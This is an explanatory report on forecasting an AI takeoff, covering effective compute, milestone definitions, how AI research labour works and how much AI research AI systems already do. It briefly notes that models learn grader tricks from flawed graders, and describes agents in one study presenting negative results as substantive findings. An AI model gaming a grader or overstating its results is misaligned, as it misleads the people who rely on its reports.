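# The research work needed to reach superintelligence, and how forecasters model its labour and compute

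## What is a takeoff, and what does AI research produce?

An AI takeoff is the period between the arrival of AI systems that automate much of AI research and the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence), meaning AI systems far better than humans at every cognitive task. A takeoff could last months or decades, or it could stall partway. Its length matters mainly because, during a short one, AI might change faster than governments and companies can adapt.

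Forecasters distinguish takeoff from "timelines", the time until AI can automate AI research, but they define the start of takeoff differently. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, starts takeoff when AI can do a researcher's whole job. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts it earlier, when AI can do only the coding. Its median forecast reaches superintelligence about a year after that, with very wide uncertainty. The same course of events can therefore count as a one-year takeoff under one definition and a shorter takeoff under another.

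### Chips and software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes two ways that AI systems improve. Developers can use more computing power ("compute") by buying more or better chips. For example, GPT-3 was more or less a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and hold a conversation. Developers can also improve the software, which here means everything apart from the chips: the structure of the model, how it learns, the data it learns from, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a finished model use tools or work through a long task.

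Software is most of what an AI company's researchers produce. A better training method can go into the next model almost at once, while a better chip design needs factories and takes a long time to reach volume production. For this reason, much work on takeoff examines how far software alone could go with a fixed stock of chips. If progress kept speeding up without more or better chips, the result would be what Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. They hold chips fixed to isolate the feedback loop in which AI improves the software that makes AI, though they do not expect chip supplies to stand still in reality.

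To put software progress into a model, forecasters need a number for it. The usual choice is algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Halve the compute needed and *A* doubles. Multiplying *A* by the training compute actually used, *T*, gives effective compute:

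effective compute = *A* × *T*

Suppose a company needs 8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model to some level of skill, and a year of research cuts that to 2 × 10²⁵, so *A* has risen fourfold. If the company now uses the full 8 × 10²⁵ operations with the new method, it should get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 32 × 10²⁵. That larger figure is its effective compute. Doubling the chips as well would raise effective compute to 64 × 10²⁵. This accounting is convenient because it makes better software and more hardware interchangeable.

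*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess that software improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Using a narrower measure, Cunningham and colleagues find that the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year. Much of the gap may come from what is measured, since accuracy at predicting text misses most of what later training adds to a model's usefulness.

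The gain from an innovation can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so no single value of *A* describes the improvement. Some of the past decade's software progress may therefore have come from larger training runs making better use of a few old ideas. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not count on repeating that progress.

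### What companies use compute for

The best-known use of compute is training the final model. Companies also use it for experiments, where researchers test ideas, often at small scale, before committing a large training run to them. The third use is inference, which means running finished models. Most inference today serves customers, but in a takeoff the important part is running AI workers that do research.

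All three draw on the same chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips for those researchers' experiments. Dean (2025) guessed at the split for a leading company in *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027. He put training runs at 40% of compute in 2024, experiments at 4% and AI research workers at 1%. By the last quarter of 2027 in the scenario, those shares are 20%, 35% and 6%. The rest goes to serving customers, generating synthetic training data and monitoring AI systems. He held the share for AI workers at 6% because a larger one would provide plenty of labour but leave too little compute for its experiments.

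It is uncertain how much compute companies already devote to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs behind released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Dean probably counts some of this as training, so the two sets of figures do not directly contradict each other. The difference still matters, because a company that devotes 4% of its chips to experiments can multiply that budget several times over by moving chips from other uses, while a company that already devotes most of its research compute to exploration has much less room to do so.

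### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into steps, each ending in a defined kind of AI system. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revised the definitions for its newer model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results.

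| Milestone | April 2025 definition | December 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC), replaced by automated coder (AC) | SC: with 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each completing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder | AC: with 5% of the project's compute and no human coders, the AI is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
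| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents | Has the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, using 1% of compute; also qualifies as an AC |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers, on a logarithmic scale; the 30-times conditions still apply | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the same gap, in standard deviations; compute limits as for the SAR |
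| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best professional by twice the gap between the median and best professionals, at every cognitive task | Exceeds the best humans by twice that gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The "30 times faster" condition applies to finishing tasks, so an agent could meet it by thinking faster, or by making fewer mistakes at an ordinary speed. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 such agents, each working 30 times faster, which is equivalent to 900,000 top coders. The newer AC need only replace the existing coding staff. This is a much weaker requirement, so readers can infer little about when an SC would arrive from a forecast date for an AC.

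To illustrate the SIAR definition, suppose the best researcher's labour is worth 4 times the median researcher's. On a logarithmic scale that gap is two doublings. A SIAR stands twice that gap, or four doublings, above the best researcher, so its labour is worth 16 times the best researcher's and 64 times the median researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland also word the condition as "2 doublings more" than the human gap. The two wordings agree only when the human gap is itself two doublings, and their calculations use the doubled gap. In the December version, if the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above the median. No human population contains anyone at that level, so the milestone extrapolates from differences between people and assumes that the scale is still meaningful far beyond the human range.

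Between SIAR and ASI, the AI Futures Project adds a milestone for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". The last step, where an AI that excels at AI research also becomes excellent at law or biology, has the weakest modelling.

Two more quantities are needed to estimate the time between milestones. Human-only years are the time that human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help and with fixed hardware. The progress multiplier, which the AI Futures Project now calls "R&D uplift", is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without. If a company learns in one week what would otherwise take it five weeks, the multiplier is 5. At a steady multiplier of 25, ten human-only years of research would take about five months.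 In practice the multiplier should rise as the AI improves, so Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate the increase. They put the multiplier at only 5 for the superhuman coder, despite its 900-fold supply of coding labour, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

### From Good's argument to measurable inputs

The idea is older than any of these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good wanted such a machine built, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

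His argument contains no quantities. Yudkowsky later recast it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about growth rates, asking what return a mind gets from reinvesting its thinking in improving itself. Meanwhile, other researchers were estimating how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. The fullest of these estimates was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 combined the two lines of work. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate a fifth of them. As AI takes over more tasks, the supply of research labour grows. An equation from growth economics relates that labour, and the compute used for experiments, to improvements in software. Better software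 raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, later extended the approach to investment and output across the economy.

Davidson's inputs were still partly guesses, but other people could check and update them, which they couldn't do with Good's "unquestionably". With his original settings, the model's date for AI that can do almost everything a person can was 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

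### Why automation does not guarantee acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues dispute that word. Progress may well jump to a higher speed when AI first replaces human researchers, but full automation does not determine whether progress then keeps getting faster.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Its first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, and the better software lets the same chips supply twice as much research labour. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third about three and a half. Progress then accelerates, as in Good's explosion, at least until something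 else limits it.

Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that software progress would accelerate after the initial jump. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that with present-day AI, which automates only part of the research, the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

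A takeoff faces four limits. First, ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. The example also assumed that twice the labour does twice the work, and the other three limits are reasons to doubt that. The second is that research does not divide neatly among any number of workers, since some steps cannot begin until others have finished, and copies of one AI may share the same blind spots. Third, experiments need computing power, and researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. Fourth, experiments take time. A training run that needs three months on the available chips still needs three months if there are a million AI researchers.

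## What would automated AI researchers do each day?

How much each of these limits slows a takeoff depends on how human AI researchers spend their time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for *Automation of AI R&D*. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models, and the others worked on areas such as new model designs and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Eight people are too few for reliable percentages, but they described the steps of their work in much the same way. They still did most of it by hand, so their accounts give a fair picture of what AI workers would have to take over.

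### The research cycle

A project starts with an idea about what might make a model better. Owen's interviewees distinguished choosing a research direction from the more detailed work of planning experiments, which senior researchers sometimes leave to junior ones. One interviewee plans each experiment to have two distinct possible outcomes, so that the result can distinguish between two hypotheses.

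The researcher then writes a first version of the code, often by adding to something simple that works. It rarely runs correctly the first time. One interviewee guessed that debugging takes 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another described hunting for a fault by training on a single machine, checking that this works, then adding the other parts back one at a time. Bugs that let the program finish but give wrong numbers are harder to find than bugs that stop it, because no error message shows where the fault lies.

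Once the code works on tiny runs, the researcher trains a small model with the new idea and compares it with a model trained without the idea. Someone has to book the chips, start the jobs and watch for failed machines or unstable training. Interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned this work, but it was a significant part of the job for those who trained large models. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned runs.

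After analysing the results, the researcher often has to go back a few steps, because a strange result needs its own hypothesis and experiment. If the idea still looks good, the team tries it on larger models, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Ideas that still work go into the company's main training run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how this might look over a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes to one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small-scale run a week, with much smaller runs in between to test its code. While one team is writing code or studying its results, the chips run another team's experiment. Denain and Wu attributed little of OpenAI's research compute to final runs, so the claim about the large run may not hold everywhere, but the teams' weekly schedule doesn't depend on it.

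Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning is extremely important, but it seems to take little time, while coding and debugging take far more. An AI that did all the coding would therefore free up most of a researcher's hours but leave the planning to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland build their forecast on this difference. They divide research into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). The "superhuman coder" in their forecast outperforms humans only at implementation.

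### The other work that makes models better

AI companies do plenty of useful work besides testing new ideas. O\*NET, the standard American database of jobs and their tasks, is too vague to describe this work usefully. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore tried to list all of the work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which has more than sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to customers.

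How easily someone can check a task's result and how much compute the task needs both help predict when AI will take it over. If the result is easy to check, a developer can train an AI on the task by rewarding the attempts that pass. Easy checking also lets the trained AI make hundreds of attempts and keep the best one, provided each attempt uses little compute.

The ratings below are rough, and tasks within a row can differ a lot. A training environment is a set of tasks that a model practises on, and a grader is the program or model that scores its attempts.

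| Work | Is success cheap to check? | Does it need much compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing low-level chip code, which controls exactly how a chip carries out an operation | Yes: compare the output with the old code's and time both | Little |
| Writing and debugging experiment code | Mostly: crashes are obvious, but silent errors are not | Little, unless a bug appears only in large runs |
| Infrastructure: keeping clusters and training runs healthy | Mostly: failed machines and idle chips show up quickly | Little extra, though some faults appear only on very large clusters |
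| Building training environments and graders | Partly: people can spot-check scores, but only a training run shows whether the practice helps | Moderate to high |
| Producing and filtering data | Partly: train small models on different data and compare them | Moderate to high |
| Evaluating models | Partly: a score is cheap, but knowing whether it predicts real usefulness is not | Low to moderate |
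| Safety testing | Often not: a clean result can mean a safe model or a weak test | Low to moderate |
| Changing a model's structure or training method | At small scale only: the gain may vanish in larger models | High |
| Choosing research directions | No: the answer may take months or years | Little itself, but it determines how the company uses the rest |

By these criteria, AI should take over chip code and ordinary programming early, and choosing research directions late. Owen's eight interviewees expected roughly the same order. They all thought automation over the following five years would centre on implementation, and they considered high-level planning and analysing results harder to automate.

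They were less sure about performance engineering, or making working code run faster. One interviewee thought the AI of 2024 reasoned too shallowly about hardware to design good chip code. AI has since become very good at some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This is a single task, and Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the result suggests that how easily work can be checked may predict its automation better than how hard it seems to the people who do it.

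*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole field. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own work, so AI may automate it before most other jobs. The paper also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, which is a reason for caution about the tasks at the easy end of the table.

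A company would use training environments to teach an AI the skills it lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a future environment might require an AI to replicate a paper, to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or to predict the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. Predicting results is the most practical of these to grade, since a company could use experiments it has already run. Judging whether research made a substantial contribution to its field is much harder. A flawed grader also does harm, because the model learns whatever earns a high score, including tricks. These grading problems are a large part of why AIs will probably get good at coding before they develop research taste.

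### One idea, with and without AI workers

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, after each batch of training data. Suppose a researcher suspects that the usual optimiser adjusts some parts of the network too little, and devises a new one to correct this. The figures in this example are illustrative.

In the first week, the researcher plans a fair comparison of the old and new optimisers. Any optimiser does better once tuned, so the researcher will test each with four settings of the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. That makes eight training runs of ten hours each. Writing the code takes three days, including test runs of a few minutes on one chip. The team's weekly slot on the shared chips is on Thursday night, when all eight runs start at the same time. By morning, the new optimiser looks no better than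 the old one.

The researcher now has to work out whether the idea is bad or the code is wrong. After two days of searching, they find that the code updates one shared set of parameters twice at every step, which made the trained model slightly worse but never caused a crash. The rerun can't start until the following Thursday. This time the new optimiser matches the old one's accuracy with 15% less compute.

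In the third week, the team repeats the comparison at 10 and 100 times the compute, and the saving falls to 11% and then 8%. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 4% at 10,000 times the original compute. Even 4% of an expensive training run might be worth having, but an optimiser that became unstable halfway through would cost far more than it saved. In the fourth week, someone senior decides whether to pay for a larger trial. If the trial goes well, engineers must still adapt the optimiser to run across thousands of chips and check that it works alongside every other change planned for the main run.

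With superhuman coders, the researcher explains the idea on Monday morning. Within minutes, several AI workers write the code separately, test each version on the same tiny model and compare the results. One version treats the shared parameters differently, which leads the workers to find the double adjustment before any large run begins. But the workers are copies of one AI, so they could all make the same mistake, and then this check would miss the bug.

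The eight runs start the same morning rather than on Thursday. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that a company today spreads its chips over many teams partly because a single team would leave them idle, or use them for something unimportant, while it wrote code. When writing code takes minutes, the company can give its most valuable project far more of the chips for a while. The AI workers also have time to make the experiment more informative, perhaps by testing whether the gain depends on the kind of data.

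AI workers watch all eight runs as they happen. In 2025, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly ran overnight with nobody watching. When a machine fails, the workers restart its run within minutes from the last saved copy. After one hour, five of the eight settings are clearly behind, so the workers stop them, and the experiment uses 35 hours of running time instead of 80. Stopping early can be a mistake because some settings start slowly and finish ahead, so the workers need to be good at judging which settings won't catch up.

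The other three runs still take ten hours, and the result is ready on Monday night. The AI workers have done in a day what took the human team almost two weeks. But the larger comparisons take about as long as before, and the researcher still has to look at 15%, 11% and 8% and decide what to do. Forecasters disagree about how much faster research as a whole would go, which depends on how much of the time was spent on coding before.

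### What people still decide

At the superhuman-coder stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to manage large teams of AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues divide the work that companies can hand over to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Decisions include direction-setting (choosing the questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model). They find that companies have handed over decision-making least. AI does much of the execution and review, but people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

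Choosing experiments and implementing them are harder to separate than these categories suggest. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

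So the agents did much of what Kokotajlo and Lifland would call experiment selection. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and an agent with a clear score to aim at can learn which experiments are worthwhile by trying them. The result also "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so a high score didn't necessarily mean the company could use the method. The work left to people included noticing that difference and writing a better rubric next time.

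People may also find it harder to judge results when they no longer do the work that produced them. Two of Owen's interviewees said researchers need to know the details of their own code. One argued that writing something truly new yourself makes you see every decision it involves, and that you need this knowledge when something later goes wrong. A researcher who manages hundreds of AI workers would lose much of it. In 2026, an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Good written summaries from the AI workers might help, but someone would have to check those too.

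### When AI also has research taste

A superhuman AI researcher would take over the remaining decisions. In the optimiser example, it would see the saving shrink from 15% to 8% and respond without waiting for a meeting. It might drop the idea, or work out why larger models benefit less and change the rule.

Better taste would also change how AI workers use the chips. A superhuman coder can stop a run once it has clearly worked or failed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI researchers to stop a run as soon as the next experiment seems more valuable than continuing the current one, which could be much earlier. With so much labour available, they could put far more thought into each design and result. Some would move to work that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as theory and interpretability. Skipping experiments that an AI researcher correctly predicts would teach it nothing might save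 the most compute.

If AI doesn't acquire taste, the people who have it become the scarce resource. Cunningham and colleagues point out that each additional AI worker would then add less than the last, because they would all depend on the same few humans for direction.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure taste separately from coding skill. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It gave AI research agents roughly the information the human researchers had started with, then compared the agents' decisions with the humans'. Across 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reach the key decisions. This is limited evidence of poor taste, since there is often more than one good way to tackle a problem. *TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to measuring taste by using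 eight newly written research tasks to test how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, separately from how well it carries them out. It doesn't test how well a model chooses which problem to work on, which may be the hardest part to test.

### What the AI researchers would discover

None of this describes the discoveries that would lead to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland name some broad kinds of improvement that could turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher, including more efficient model structures, better training environments and better algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They don't propose a particular structure or algorithm. They estimate the amount of research needed for the later milestones by comparing them with the earlier ones, but don't say what the research would be about.

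This is partly unavoidable, since anyone who could describe the discoveries in detail would already have made much of the progress. It matters less if the necessary research is mostly routine. Anthropic argues that it largely is, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI workers are already good at that kind of work. On this view, a forecaster can estimate how quickly the cycle will repeat without knowing what it will discover.

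But automating the routine work may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI rapidly improves at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, which would limit overall progress. Current tests can't settle this, because they mostly use tasks with a score. *AutoLab* (2026), a set of long engineering and machine-learning tasks for AI agents, describes itself as a benchmark for "measurable auto-research" and not for scientific discovery in the broadest sense. An agent could do very well on such tasks and still be unable to invent an architecture as important as the Transformer.

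Epoch AI notes that future AI systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. If so, a list of today's tasks would miss most of what matters. AI workers might not need memos if they can share what they know more directly. They might also test thousands of ideas that no human team would have had time to code.

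## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

AI systems now write most of the code at one leading AI company and a growing share at others, but people still decide most of what the code is for. The evidence comes partly from companies' own records, which cover real research but which outsiders cannot check, and partly from independent researchers' tests, which others can examine but which cover only a handful of projects.

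### What the companies report

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's own tracking. People probably wrote only part of the rest by hand, because it includes files that other software generates. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can write and run code. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate of at least 90%, which includes scripts and experimental code.

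OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI work a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

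Running time is a poor measure of work done. Four agents that each spend eight hours on the same hopeless approach add four workdays to the total. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. But without the starting share, readers can't tell whether the agents now use a large or small part of that compute.

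In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents did on tasks researchers had given them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

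That figure covers only successes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail. An agent would probably need more help on a random sample of research tasks than on these. So OpenAI's claim can be true by its own definition even if the "intern" still needs someone to check on it during an ordinary day's work.

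Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its entire AI research and development is automated with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

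Anthropic used its own models to rate these levels from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias in AI's favour could not by itself explain a rise from 1% to 26%, but the scale could explain some of it. Work counts as "led" only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of them into it. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how important the work was.

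Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. That may be enough agents to meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's standard for a superhuman coder, but agents that need help with a day's work are far too slow to meet it.

### Why more code is not more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

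Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, since it would never have assigned an engineer to the job for that long. Code output is also growing well beyond AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, but the amount of useful software probably hasn't grown 14-fold.

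Kwa (2026), at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how writing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree.

One common model of research output multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power (its weight) that reflects its importance. If code has a weight of one half and AI changes no other input, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If the weight is one third, it gives exactly twice as much. If AI also takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the two results fall to 2 and about 1.6. These weights are illustrative and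 not Kwa's, but they show why people who accept the eightfold figure can still disagree about whether researchers have become twice as productive.

Researchers report higher numbers when asked directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. For the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. They think the size of such figures is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear.

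There is good reason to distrust the size of these self-reported gains. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the trial is no guide to how fast developers work today. But since developers misjudged even the direction of the effect in 2025, they could easily misjudge its size in 2026. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own poll, and expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold.

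METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If the survey overstated current gains, correcting that would not fix this omission, which could lead the report to underestimate future gains.

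Anthropic estimates a smaller speedup for its research as a whole than these individual gains might suggest. According to the Benzinga article *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI has made its research significantly faster, but that the company does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast as it would without AI.

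Less than a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's research could be consistent with researchers who each produce two or even four times as much. Someone who writes experiments four times faster still has to wait for chips to run them, and colleagues still have to review the code. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also reports that its staff produce far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. For a takeoff forecast, the pace of the company's research matters much more than the amount of code, and less than a doubling is far below the fivefold multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the superhuman coder.

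### What independent tests find

In most benchmarks of research agents, the agent tries to improve its score on a fixed metric. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-Bench uses 75 past competitions in building machine-learning models. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to train small language models to answer questions better.

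Agents have become very good at some of this work. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues looked at the reports that companies publish with new models and found that AI generally does better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but still solves few complex debugging problems.

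Such tasks leave out much of research, including deciding what to test and what evidence would settle the question. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. A system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that passing peer review is a weak test. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers accepted by the other. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that are accepted.

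Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. The agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the result as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

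The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments on specialised chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The authors found that the agents had made unprincipled choices of data and experiments and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

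The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But they then tested these ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets, got negative results, and presented them as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their text. They could apparently recognise a problem when a reviewer pointed it out, but they didn't conclude that they needed a different experiment.

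The agents had six days for work that took the original authors months, but more time might not have helped much. Both agents finished with hours left and had spent less than half of their budget for running the model, even though they had instructions to use the rest.

The study's other limits are more serious. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent, Codex. It failed in nearly all the same ways, so the first result probably wasn't a quirk of one model or the software around it. The researchers plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The result may not hold for long, because AI has improved quickly at other research tasks.

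Agents succeeded in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, where they had a clear score to aim at. In the shadow evaluations, where they failed, they had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress. This contrast is the strongest evidence so far that the skill agents lack is judgement about open-ended work, though a sample of two is too small to show how often they would fail.

### Which parts of the research cycle AI does

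AI does most of the building and much of the troubleshooting. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, with Claude itself judging success. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and it found the single setting responsible in about two hours, a task that Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days.

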